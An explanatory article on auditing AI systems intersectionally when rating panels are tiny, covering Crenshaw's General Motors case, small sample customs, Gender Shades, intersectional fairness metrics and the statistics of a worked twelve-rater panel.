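# Intersectional audits of AI systems with very few raters

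## Intersectional audits and the people who do the rating

In an audit of an AI system, investigators check methodically how the system behaves, such as whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice or whether a hiring tool rejects some applicants more often than others. In an intersectional audit, they examine how the system treats people who belong to several social groups at once, such as Black disabled women, or how those people judge the system. The idea comes from American legal scholarship of the 1980s. The main practical difficulty is that the more identities an auditor combines, the fewer people share all of them.

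Many questions about a chatbot, such as whether a reply is insulting or safe to give a distressed stranger, are matters of judgment, so auditors use raters, people who judge an AI system's outputs. All the raters in one audit make up its panel. Some raters score each reply on a scale, some pick the better of two replies, and some only mark which topics a reply touches on. Language models now do part of this work. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers from the leading computational-linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025 and found that human evaluation of long-form text was declining and evaluation by language models was apparently rising. However, researchers still use human ratings to evaluate automated judges, so a weakness in the human panel can carry over to the automated one.

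Carelessness explains only some of the disagreement between raters. One rater may find a joke about a wheelchair user harmless, while another finds it similar to the abuse strangers shout in the street. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which raters' demographic background affected their judgments of offensiveness, and their social and political attitudes affected their judgments of sexism and misogyny. A panel's average rating therefore depends partly on who is on the panel.

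### The General Motors case

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), a critique of American discrimination law. She argued that judges worked within a "single-axis framework," considering race and sex one at a time. They modeled each kind of discrimination on the people who were otherwise advantaged, so sex discrimination came to mean what happened to white women and race discrimination came to mean what happened to Black men.

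Her first example was a lawsuit that five Black women brought over layoffs at a General Motors assembly plant in St. Louis. The facts below come from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Until May 1970, GM kept women off most of the production line. Some women worked in the cushion room, which made seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. The only Black woman at the plant before 1970 was a janitor. GM then began hiring Black women for production, most of them in 1973, and by the end of that year 155 of the plant's roughly 8,500 workers were Black women. In January 1974, during a recession, GM cut more than 2,000 jobs under a union contract that required it to lay off the most recently hired workers first. The layoffs covered workers hired after May 24, 1968, including every Black woman in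 production.

The trial judge considered the sex and race claims separately. He found no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate, because GM had hired women for years. Crenshaw points out that those women were white. The judge saw a viable race claim but wanted the plaintiffs to join another race case already pending against GM. They objected that their case was not purely about race. He replied that they could sue over race or over sex "but not a combination of both," and he worried about new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination."

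Separate comparisons by sex and by race can miss a layoff rule that harms Black women in particular. When women are compared with men, the women in the cushion room count as evidence that GM hired women. Comparing Black workers with white workers averages Black women's records with those of Black men.

The appeals court did "not subscribe entirely" to the judge's reasoning. After two new Supreme Court decisions, it upheld part of the outcome on other grounds and reversed the rest. Crenshaw also notes that other courts had accepted that the law protects Black women as such. Her account of the judge's mistake has lasted. She compared discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where cars may come from any road and sometimes from several at once. Black women may face the same discrimination as white women, the same as Black men, or both together. They may also face discrimination particular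 to Black women, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination." Later theorists, including Patricia Hill Collins and Leslie McCall, took the idea further. It means that an auditor can't get a result for Black women by combining a result for women with a result for Black people.

Looking at Black women separately can leave numbers too small to establish discrimination, a problem Crenshaw also found in the courts. The plaintiff in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* had statistics showing that between 1976 and 1979 Black women held at most 2.2 percent of the company's first-level supervisory jobs and none of the jobs in its top labor grades. But she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, so the court would not let her represent all women or all Black employees, and she could not use the overall figures for either group. The numbers for Black women alone were so small that two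 more promotions would have brought the group up to its expected share of supervisors, and the court declined to find discrimination.

### Too few people in the data, or too few on the panel

Anyone who audits an AI system intersectionally eventually runs into Moore's difficulty. An axis is one dimension of identity, such as gender, race or disability. A cell is the group of people who share one value on every axis in use. With those three axes, Black disabled women are a cell, while Black women are a larger group made up of two cells. A disaggregated evaluation reports a system's results separately for each group instead of as one average. A cell can run short of people in two different places.

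The shortage may be in the data auditors use to test a system. A hospital that wants to check a tool for spotting skin cancer might have photographs of ten thousand patients, of whom nine are Black disabled women. The hospital can learn very little from the tool's error rate on those nine. Moore had this kind of problem, because she had too few of the people whose treatment was in dispute. In principle, the remedy is to collect more records.

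An audit can also have too few raters from a particular group. A chatbot can produce any number of replies about Black disabled women, but there are few Black disabled women on the panel to judge them. This problem is easier to overlook than a shortage of test data, because a file with thousands of ratings looks like a lot of evidence whether ten people produced it or a thousand. More test data would have helped the hospital, but it doesn't help an auditor whose panel has only one member, or none, from the group in question.

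### Why so many panels have about a dozen members

Small panels are common in research on how people use computers. In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine (2016) counted the participants in every user study published in 2014 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The numbers ranged from 1 to 916,000. The most common was 12, used in 57 studies, a tenth of those that reported a number. The median was 18, and 70 percent of the studies had fewer than 30 participants.

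Newer counts in narrower fields are similar. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) surveys 48 papers on language-model tools for working with charts and graphics. Of these, 25 included a user evaluation, and the median number of participants was again 12. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021) reports a slightly higher median for research on disability, 18 participants across 451 papers published between 2010 and 2019. Nine in ten user-study papers in that field included disabled people or older adults. All these figures count participants in many kinds of user studies, so they are only a rough guide to the size of rating panels.

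Caine describes several ways researchers choose a sample size. For statistical work, the most defensible is a power analysis, in which researchers calculate how many participants they need for a good chance of detecting an effect, given its expected size, the noise in their data and the risk of error they will accept. Interviewers may stop at saturation, when further interviews bring no new themes. Money, time and the supply of suitable people also limit sample sizes, and many researchers follow the custom in their field. Caine published her count partly to make those customs visible, but she warns that a sample size isn't right just because it is common.

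Researchers often seem to choose sample sizes by custom. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 5 of 519 experimental papers at CHI used a power analysis, and Mei and colleagues found that power analyses were extremely rare in their field. Researchers also pass the customary numbers on. *A Guide to Evaluating the Experience of Media and Arts Technology* (2023) recommends at least 10 participants for a proof of concept, and ideally many more, then mentions that 12 is the most common number at CHI.

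Small studies can miss even large effects. Caine calculated that an experiment in which 17 participants each try two conditions has a power of 0.49 to detect a large effect, so it would miss one about half the time. Seventeen is the average sample size for in-person experiments of that design. The calculation is for a comparison that uses every participant, before anyone divides them by race, gender and disability. Caine also insists that no threshold exists below which a sample is worthless. Each extra participant adds something, though less as the sample grows, so whether twelve people are enough depends on the question.

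### Small panels in recent AI evaluations

Evaluations that need experts tend to have few raters because expert time is expensive. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians all judged language models' answers to the same core set of 200 medical questions. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), which studied language models as reviewers of scientific papers, thirteen computer scientists, three of them co-authors, looked over the cases in which the models had most favored machine-written work. Kunilovskaya and colleagues relied on twelve annotators, from master's students to professors, to build the reference set for their survey.

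The panel in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, is more typical of commercial rating work. For the study, PaLM, an older Google model, wrote 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities around the world. Three raters marked the themes in each description, and a theme counted as present if at least two of them marked it. Eight of the ten cities that scored highest on culture were in the West, while nine of the ten that scored lowest were in Africa or Asia. Eleven professional data labelers in India did the 7,500 readings in December 2022, an average of about 680 each. The paper's only other sentence about who they were is "We did not collect demographic data."

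The gap may not matter much for this task, because judging whether a paragraph mentions museums depends less on a rater's own experience than judging whether a joke is degrading. But Qadri and colleagues concede that their raters may have lacked the cultural knowledge to judge so many places accurately, and nobody can now check whether the women among the eleven marked the descriptions differently from the men. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that this omission is common across 1,603 language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. Researchers frequently report how they recruited raters and how much material those raters covered, but often leave out social and demographic details, especially when the purpose was to evaluate a model.

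### A panel of twelve

Suppose that an auditor does collect those details. The auditor takes 100 replies from a chatbot and has twelve raters label every one of them safe or unsafe, which yields 1,200 labels. All twelve read the same 100 replies, as the ten physicians did with their core questions, so no rater looks stricter than another merely through having drawn the worse replies. The auditor records gender, race and disability, with two values on each axis, and this makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. The panel is invented, and its members are distributed like this:

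| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, non-disabled | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Black, non-disabled | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| White, disabled | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Black, disabled | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **6** | **6** | **12** |

Using two values per axis is a simplification, and many real raters would fit neither. The panel looks reasonable when each axis is considered separately. Half of its 12 members are women, 4 are Black and 3 are disabled, which is more variety than many evaluations can document. But combining the axes quickly leaves very few raters in each group. Of the 6 women, 2 are Black, and one of those 2 is disabled. Only three groups have more than one rater: white non-disabled men, white non-disabled women and Black non-disabled men. Four groups have one rater each, and the panel has no Black disabled men.

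Recruiting more carefully would help only up to a point. If the auditor added a fourth axis, such as age under or over forty, there would be 16 cells, and at least 4 would be empty whichever twelve people took part. The St. Louis judge's remark about permutation and combination was a poor reason to turn five plaintiffs away, but the number of groups does multiply with each added axis. The results also depend on individuals. If the one Black disabled woman on this panel fell ill and another Black disabled woman replaced her, all 100 labels for that cell would come from a different person.

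## How intersectional theory becomes a list of groups to measure

An auditor has to draw up the list of groups to measure, because intersectional theory doesn't supply one. The auditor chooses the axes, such as gender and race, and the categories on each axis, then crosses the categories to form cells. The auditor then chooses a measure, such as an error rate or the share of replies that raters call unsafe, and decides which cells to compare. Different choices produce different audits of the same system. For the panel of twelve raters, adding a third gender category would increase the number of cells from eight to twelve, as many as there are raters, while dropping disability instead would leave four.

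Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, recommend choosing axes on both theoretical grounds (which inequalities matter for the population and the outcome) and practical ones (which inequalities the data record, how well, and how many people fall into each combination). Their worked example crosses sex, race, education, income and age in simulated health data on 33,000 people. This produces 384 groups, some with fewer than ten members. They use four income bands and advise against eighteen, which would create many more small groups for little benefit.

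Most researchers cross only a few axes. *Intersectionality in quantitative research* (Bauer, Churchill and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 681 articles that applied intersectionality to numerical data, and nearly three quarters of them crossed just two or three axes. About three quarters included sex or gender, 71 percent included race or ethnicity, and a third included socioeconomic status.

The categories on an axis can matter as much as the axis itself. "Asian Pacific Islander," once a single group on the U.S. census, covers Hmong, Japanese, Cambodian and Indian Americans, among others. Leftover categories can also be misleading. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) cites a finding that 97 percent of people who gave their race as "Other" in the 2000 census also marked themselves as Hispanic. Discarding "Other" as miscellaneous would have excluded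 a large, mostly Hispanic group from the analysis.

### McCall's three approaches and Collins's matrix

Bauer and colleagues summarize three approaches to categories that the sociologist Leslie McCall distinguished. In an intercategorical approach, researchers compare outcomes across many intersections. In an intracategorical approach, they study the complexity of experience within one group. In an anticategorical approach, they criticize sorting people into fixed categories.

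These approaches would lead to different audits of a chatbot. An intercategorical auditor would calculate the share of replies that raters in each cell called unsafe and look for gaps between cells, which is what the panel of twelve is set up to do. An intracategorical auditor might give all twelve places to Black disabled women and ask why they disagree with one another. An anticategorical auditor would start with the recruitment form, asking whether a deaf rater and a rater with chronic pain should have the same value on the disability axis, and who decided that there were two genders. Bauer and colleagues found that most work on quantitative methods has been intercategorical, so an auditor looking for a ready-made technique will usually end up comparing cells.

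The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins was more concerned with power. Her term "matrix of domination" refers to how systems such as racism and sexism are organized together in a society. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) explains that she located power in four domains: structural, disciplinary, cultural and interpersonal. For a chatbot, the structural domain would include who owns the company and which customers it builds for. The disciplinary domain would include the rules for raters, and whether a rater who often disagrees with the majority loses work. The cultural domain would include stereotypes in the replies, and the interpersonal domain would include how the chatbot treats a particular user. An audit that consists of labeling replies covers parts of the cultural and interpersonal domains and almost nothing of the structural and disciplinary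 ones.

### Gender Shades

The best-known intersectional audit of an AI system is intercategorical. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru first looked at existing collections of test photographs and found too few darker-skinned women. A U.S. government collection of 500 public figures included only about 22 (4.4 percent).

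Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries' parliaments ranked well for gender parity, and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin color. The researchers used skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and include people of many skin tones. They also had reason to expect error rates to differ by skin type, because default camera settings favor lighter skin. A dermatologist assigned each face one of six skin types, which they merged into "lighter" and "darker." They labeled gender from names, titles and appearance, using two categories because the audited products did. The smallest of the four resulting groups, darker women, had about 270 people.

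These were the error rates, in percent:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The Face++ results show most clearly what was gained by combining gender and skin type. The error rate was 34.5 percent for darker-skinned women, far higher than the 21.3 percent for all women or the 16.5 percent for all darker-skinned people. Darker-skinned men had the lowest error rate of the four groups, so an auditor who looked only at skin type would have mistaken a problem that almost entirely affected women for one that affected darker-skinned people in general.

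Poorer photographs could have explained some of this, since the portraits from African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South African members, whose portraits were consistent and of good quality. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The researchers cautioned that skin tone itself might not be the cause, since darker skin might go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data.

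The findings had consequences outside research. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that large technology companies pulled back their facial recognition systems after public scrutiny of the systems' accuracy for Black women. The groups were actually defined by skin type, but people often describe the results this way. The findings seem to have affected auditing practice less. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) write in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* that recent bias audits mostly ignore intersections.

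Buolamwini and Gebru had two advantages over an auditor with a small panel. They had a gender label for every parliamentarian, so they could count the products' errors, whereas a safety auditor has only the raters' judgments. They could also add people to a cell by downloading more portraits.

### Scoring many groups at once

Researchers can report results for four groups in a table. With several hundred groups, they usually want a single measure of whether a system treats any group badly, and they have defined this measure in several ways.

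Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) begin *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* with an invented classifier that accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are the same size, the classifier accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so it looks fair when race and gender are checked separately, even though it rejects every Black woman. They call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a desired result.

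Their measure gives each group a score:

score = (group's share of the population) × (gap between the group's rate and the overall rate)

A classifier passes if no group's score exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 points below average, so they score 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. Because the gap is multiplied by the group's share of the population, a large gap in a small group can score lower than a small gap in a large group. A 30-point gap in a group that makes up 1 percent of the population scores 0.003, while a 2-point gap in a group that makes up 40 percent scores 0.008. An auditor using a threshold of 0.005 would flag the 2-point gap but not the 30-point gap.

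Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population because nobody can accurately estimate the gap in a tiny group. The product is easier to estimate, since it must be close to zero for a tiny group. They also didn't want to protect every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the set of people it got wrong. An auditor therefore has to define groups by some attribute other than the error itself.

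Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object that the weighting lowers the standard for the people an intersectional audit is supposed to help. If the threshold is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1 percent of the data has essentially no protection, since a system could be wrong about every member and still pass. The weighting also discourages data collection. For example, a system that is 85 percent accurate overall but 15 percent accurate for a group making up 1 percent of the data has a weighted gap of 0.007 and passes. If the developer gathers more records and the group's share rises to 2 percent, the weighted gap becomes 0.014 and the same system fails. An auditor who applied the formula to the panel of twelve would multiply the gap for Black disabled women by one twelfth and the gap for white non-disabled men by a quarter.

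Worst-group measures have no such weights. The auditor takes the difference or ratio between the best and worst group results, so a group of five people counts as much as a group of five thousand. This is fairer in principle, but in small groups the best and worst results are often due to chance. Suppose a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time for everyone is tested on eight groups of five people. The chance that at least one group will have two or more errors, and so an error rate of at least 40 percent, is about one half. Some other group will almost certainly have no errors. About half of such audits would therefore show a gap of at least 40 percentage points, even though the system treats every group the same.

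Wang and colleagues point out that a worst-group measure also ignores the groups between the extremes. Three groups with success rates of 10, 20 and 80 percent get the same result as three groups with rates of 10, 60 and 80 percent. A small gap can also hide a consistent ranking of the groups. They trained models to predict income from census data and compared four race-and-gender groups. One correction method cut the largest gap from 13.9 points to 2.8, but on average over repeated runs, the group with the most high earners in the data still ranked above the group with the fewest. If many systems share a slight bias in the same direction, they all put the same people at a disadvantage.

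In differential fairness, which Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, proposed, the auditor compares every pair of groups by ratio. For any two groups G and H, and a rate m such as the probability of getting a loan, the requirement is

e^(−ε) ≤ m(G) / m(H) ≤ e^ε

where ε (epsilon) is zero if the rates are equal and grows as they diverge. The "four-fifths rule" in American employment law, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of another's, corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. Other researchers have extended the ratio to measures of performance, where the choice of rate matters a great deal. IBM's product classified 65.3 percent of darker women and 99.7 percent of lighter men correctly, which gives an ε of 0.42. The error rates for the same two groups, 34.7 and 0.3 percent, give 4.75. For Microsoft, which made no errors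 on lighter men, the ratio of error rates doesn't exist. Foulds and colleagues handle small groups by blending a prior assumption into the estimates, but Němeček and colleagues note that with many attributes the strength of that assumption largely determines the answer.

### Two meanings of interaction

"Interaction" means different things in intersectional theory and in statistics, and people who move between the two fields often confuse them. In the theory, racism and sexism interact when together they produce experiences that neither would produce alone. In a regression, the interaction is the part of a cell's result that is not predicted by an additive model, in which each axis has the same effect whatever a person's other identities.

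In *Gender Shades*, for example, Microsoft's error rate was 0.0 percent for lighter men, 1.7 percent for lighter women and 6.0 percent for darker men. If the effects of gender and skin tone simply added up, the rate for darker women would be 7.7 percent. It was 20.8 percent, so the interaction is 13.1 points. For Face++, the additive prediction is 5.9 percent and the interaction is 28.6 points.

The size and even the direction of a statistical interaction depend on the scale. For IBM, the additive prediction of the error rate for darker women is 18.8 percent, well below the actual 34.7 percent. But many researchers use logistic regression, in which effects multiply the odds of an error instead of adding to its probability. Among lighter-skinned people, the odds of an error were about 25 times as high for women as for men. Multiplying the odds for darker men by 25 gives a predicted error rate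 of about 78 percent for darker women. On that scale the interaction is negative, and a careless reader might conclude that darker women did better than expected. The factor of 25 is also unreliable, because the error rate of 0.3 percent for lighter men amounts to about one mistake among some 385 men. Bauer and colleagues consider additive interactions more useful for judging public health impact, and say it is unclear how often researchers who fit logistic models take the extra steps to calculate them.

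Evans and colleagues hold that finding no interaction "says nothing about the validity of intersectionality." The theory concerns what people are exposed to, while a regression describes the effect of those exposures on one outcome. An experience can be particular to a group without moving the group's average away from the additive prediction. For example, the Black disabled woman on the panel of twelve might mark one reply unsafe because she recognizes a stereotype about Black disabled women that the other eleven raters miss, and let pass another reply that several of them object to. Her total could then match the additive prediction exactly, even though nobody else on the panel judged the replies as she did.

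If, as this argument holds, a missing interaction can't count against intersectionality, then finding one can't prove it. Evans and colleagues accept this when they describe intersectionality as a framework for analysis more than a testable theory. Bauer and colleagues take a similar view and warn against assuming that people with several marginalized identities always have the worst outcomes. The theory gives an auditor a reason to look at Black disabled women separately, but it doesn't predict what the auditor will find.

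### What the categories leave out

Several critics think that crossing categories loses most of what the theory was about. Ovalle and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness that mentioned intersectionality. They scored each paper on six themes from the work of Collins and the sociologist Sirma Bilge, giving credit for a theme if the paper addressed even one of several guiding questions. By this lenient test, 97 percent of the papers dealt with complexity, which in computer science often meant using more than one axis. Only 53 percent dealt with power, and the share fell to 30 percent among papers that treated bias as purely statistical. One paper created its intersectional groups by joining the columns for ethnicity and marital status into a variable called "EthnicMarital." The sample was small and came from one search engine, and a single person may have scored many of the papers,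 but the gap between complexity and power is too wide for these limits to explain.

The philosopher Kong (2022) argues in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* that researchers have replaced the intersection of oppressions with the intersection of attributes. Sorting people by race and gender identifies Black women as a group but doesn't explain why they face discrimination. Face recognition products did badly on darker-skinned women partly because the training photographs contained few of them, and Kong traces that shortage to hiring at technology companies and to the conditions under which low-paid workers collect and label images. Equalizing error rates would not change those hiring practices or working conditions.

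Kong also describes people who fit no cell. At American airports, the operator of a body scanner selected "male" or "female" before each scan. The design researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, has described setting off an alarm with either selection. An auditor could not have compared false alarms for nonbinary and other passengers, because the system never recorded anyone as nonbinary. The panel of twelve has the same defect, since its gender axis has only two values.

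Kong's last objection is that equal rates may not be fair. Suppose that 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate program in philosophy, a field with very few Black women. If the program admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman. This satisfies statistical parity but does little to change the field's makeup. Kong thinks fairness might require a higher admission rate for the Black women. Many people would disagree, and an audit can't settle the question, but an auditor who reports parity as fairness implicitly rejects her view.

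More recent evidence suggests that these habits persist. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 empirical papers published between 2021 and 2025, along with 28 news articles, opinion pieces and reports. Many of the papers reduced being Black to skin tone or dialect, and only two treated it as anything other than a set of categorical features. 55 papers traced bias no further than the training data and 30 did not explain it at all, while 25 of the 28 media sources blamed systemic bias in institutions. Some of this difference comes from genre, since a paper that tests a model has less room for history than an essay does, and the review covered only computing research. One study it discusses tested a financial chatbot with sentences meant to represent African American English, but the sentences were crude caricatures, a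 flaw that can spoil a measurement however many people are in each cell.

The critics' arguments concern which axes an auditor picks and how the auditor explains a gap. They don't support going back to auditing one axis at a time. Ovalle and colleagues state that they don't reject comparisons between subgroups, and Buolamwini and Gebru would have missed their main result without crossed categories.

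Wang and colleagues offer advice on choosing groups for both training and evaluation. In one experiment, they trained fairness algorithms on census data in which Asian and Pacific Islander people appeared as one group, as two, or as more than ten, and measured gaps among the finest groups each time. Training on the finest labels didn't always produce the smallest gaps, and the best choice varied with the algorithm and the task. They conclude that developers should choose training categories by combining knowledge of the context with experiments. For evaluation, they advise auditors to use the finest groups they can, show uncertainty with error bars, and report the larger groups as well. If an expert thinks an important axis is missing, auditors should consider collecting data on it, with care for privacy.

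They also want auditors to have a reason for each comparison. Auditors habitually compare the best group with the worst, or compare every group with white men, which can make white men look like the norm. Following McCall, they give the example of comparing working-class women with working-class men. On the panel of twelve, an auditor who suspects that the chatbot is condescending about disability might compare disabled women with non-disabled women and leave out the white non-disabled men.

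This advice is sensible, but it requires a lot of data. In the experiment on Asian and Pacific Islander groups, Wang and colleagues dropped any group with fewer than 300 people.

### Finer groups, less data

Himmelreich and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the intersectionality problem. With n axes of two values each, there are 2ⁿ groups, and real axes often have more than two values. Their European example has three two-valued attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, which makes 2,592 groups without including age. Each added axis brings the list closer to the lives the theory describes but leaves fewer people in each group, and in a group of one, a system's accuracy can only be 0 or 100 percent.

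Kong describes the same dilemma in philosophical terms. If an auditor keeps splitting groups by more attributes, the groups eventually shrink to individuals, since 30 two-valued attributes already produce more than a billion cells. Stopping earlier requires a justification, and having enough data on the chosen groups is a poor one when another group is missing from the data because of the discrimination under study.

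Himmelreich and colleagues don't claim to solve this problem, but they suggest accounting for the uncertainty in the verdict. The auditor sets a minimum standard, say 70 percent accuracy for every group, and decides who carries the burden of proof. An "optimist" calls the system fair unless the data show that some group falls below the standard. A "pessimist" calls it unfair until the data show that every group meets it. Suppose the hospital with nine Black disabled women among its ten thousand patients has a skin cancer tool that is right about seven of them. Its accuracy for this group is then 78 percent, with a margin of error from about 55 to 100 percent. The optimist would pass the tool for this group and the pessimist would fail it, but both would acknowledge that nine patients are too few to settle whether it meets the standard.

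Even this approach fails for the smallest groups. The margin of error is 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n), where m is the accuracy and n is the size of the group. If a group has one member and the system is right about her, m equals 1 and the margin is zero, so the result appears completely certain even though it is based on a single case.

The panel of twelve has four cells with only one rater: white disabled men, white disabled women, Black disabled women and Black non-disabled women. Its two Black men are both non-disabled, so they share a cell. If the auditor dropped the disability axis, every remaining group would have at least two raters: four white men, four white women, two Black men and two Black women. But the result for Black women would average one disabled woman and one non-disabled woman, which is the kind of averaging Crenshaw objected to.

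## Which comparisons a panel of twelve allows

An auditor can't compare groups that have nobody on the panel. Suppose a group makes up 2 percent of the population and the auditor draws twelve raters at random. The chance that none of them belongs to the group is 0.98¹², or 78 percent. For a group that makes up 10 percent of the population, it is still 28 percent. If a population consisted of fifty groups of equal size, a random panel of twelve would include members of only about eleven of them on average.

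Researchers use the same arithmetic when they pilot a questionnaire and want to meet any problem with it at least once. The number of people they need is

n = ln(1 − γ) / ln(1 − π)

where π is the share of people who have the problem and γ is the desired chance of meeting at least one of them. *Perceptions of undergraduate medical students on artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey from Palestine, applied the formula to a problem affecting 5 percent of respondents and arrived at a pilot of 59 people for a 95 percent chance. For a 2 percent group, the formula gives 149. A table in *Sample size, power and effect size revisited* shows how slowly the odds improve on the way there: ten people give an 18 percent chance of meeting a 2 percent case, and thirty people give 45 percent. An auditor who wanted a 95 percent chance of at least two members, so as to see whether they agree with each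 other, would need 236 people.

An auditor can avoid this problem by reserving places for particular groups. The panel of twelve includes a Black disabled woman, probably because someone set out to recruit one. But reserving a place guarantees only that the group has a member on the panel. For example, if the auditor found her through a disability rights organization, she may see the chatbot's replies differently from Black disabled women who have never joined one.

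### When one person is the whole group

The panel fills seven of its eight cells, but four of those have only one rater. In these four cells, the auditor cannot separate the effect of the person from the effect of the group, because the same ratings reflect both.

Suppose the panel's only Black disabled woman calls 50 of the 100 replies unsafe and every other rater calls 20 unsafe. Black disabled women in general may see dangers in the replies that other people miss. Or she may be a strict rater because of her job, her temperament or a recent bad experience with a chatbot. The auditor can't separate these explanations using her ratings alone. If a second Black disabled woman joined the panel, the group explanation would become more likely if she also called 50 replies unsafe, and the individual explanation would become more likely if she called 15 unsafe.

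To judge whether a 30-point gap is unusual, the auditor has to know the between-rater variation, which is how much individuals in the same cell differ in their overall tendency to call outputs unsafe. Only cells with at least two raters provide information about it, and statisticians count that information in degrees of freedom. A cell with three raters has two degrees of freedom, because the raters' distances from their own average must add up to zero, so the first two distances fix the third. The three white non-disabled men and the three white non-disabled women therefore supply two each, and the two Black non-disabled men supply one, for a total of five.

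None of the five comes from a disabled rater or a Black woman. The width of the error bar around the Black disabled woman's result depends entirely on how much the white non-disabled raters, and two Black non-disabled men, disagree among themselves. The auditor has to assume that people in the other cells vary by the same amount, which could easily be wrong. Disability covers conditions as different as deafness and chronic pain, so disabled raters may well vary more, which would make the error bar too short.

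Cells that do supply five degrees of freedom still give a poor estimate of the standard deviation between raters. If the estimate is 10 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true value runs from about 6 to 25 points, even if individual tendencies follow a bell curve.

The auditor can gain degrees of freedom by fitting an additive model, which estimates only four numbers, a baseline and one effect for each axis, and leaves 8 of the 12 degrees of freedom. The extra three measure how far the cbell averages depart from the additive prediction. Counting them as noise assumes that there are no interactions, which is an odd assumption for an intersectional audit.

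### One rater behind three gaps

The Black disabled woman belongs to three larger groups as well as her own cell. Her extra 30 points raise the average of the six women by 5 points, the average of the four Black raters by 7.5 and the average of the three disabled raters by 10. An auditor who looked at one axis at a time would find these results, in percent of replies called unsafe:

| Axis | Groups that include her | Everyone else on that axis | Gap |
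|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women, 25 | Men, 20 | 5 |
| Race | Black raters, 27.5 | White raters, 20 | 7.5 |
| Disability | Disabled raters, 30 | Non-disabled raters, 20 | 10 |

Eleven of the twelve raters behaved identically. The twelfth, a disabled Black woman, rated the chatbot less safe, which lowered the average safety rating for all three groups she belongs to. The auditor might report that women, Black people and disabled people all find the chatbot less safe, and that disability matters most, but the disability gap is the largest only because the disabled group has the fewest raters.

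An additive regression, which estimates the three effects together, would not correct this. Fitted to the same twelve results by least squares, it adds 3.5 points for being a woman, 7.5 for being Black and 9.2 for being disabled, and it lowers the baseline for white non-disabled men from 20 percent to 16. It predicts that the Black disabled woman will call about 36 percent of the replies unsafe. This spreads roughly half of her excess over three axes that had no effect on anyone else. The white disabled man, who called 20 replies unsafe like almost everyone, now has a predicted rate of 25 percent.

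An easy safeguard is to repeat the analysis twelve times, leaving out a different rater each time. All three gaps vanish when the Black disabled woman is left out. The auditor still wouldn't know whether her ratings reflected her group or only herself, but would know not to present the gaps as three separate findings.

### What engineers can learn from twelve runs

Twelve observations is a respectable number in industrial experiments, where each observation is one run of a process under chosen settings. In the 1940s, Robin Plackett and Peter Burman developed plans for testing many factors in few runs. *What Can You Find Out from 12 Experimental Runs?* (Box and Bisgaard, 1992) describes the twelve-run version, which can test up to eleven factors with two settings each. In its example, an engineer studying surface defects on car instrument panels varied ten possible causes, and three stood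 out clearly from the noise.

In this balanced plan, each factor is set high in six runs and low in the other six. Within each group of six, every other factor is high three times and low three times. When the engineer subtracts the average result of the low runs from that of the high runs, the additive effects of all the other factors cancel. Twelve runs can therefore separate the main effects (the average effect of each factor) of up to eleven factors.

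Box and Bisgaard also point out that, for any three of the eleven factors, the twelve runs cover all eight combinations of settings, four of them twice. An auditor with three axes could copy this by recruiting two white non-disabled women, two Black non-disabled men, two white disabled men and two Black disabled women, plus one person from each of the other four cells. Six raters would then be women, six Black and six disabled. Half of the women and half of the men would be Black, and half of each gender would be disabled. This is better than the panel of twelve, which has only three disabled raters, two of them women, and no Black disabled men.

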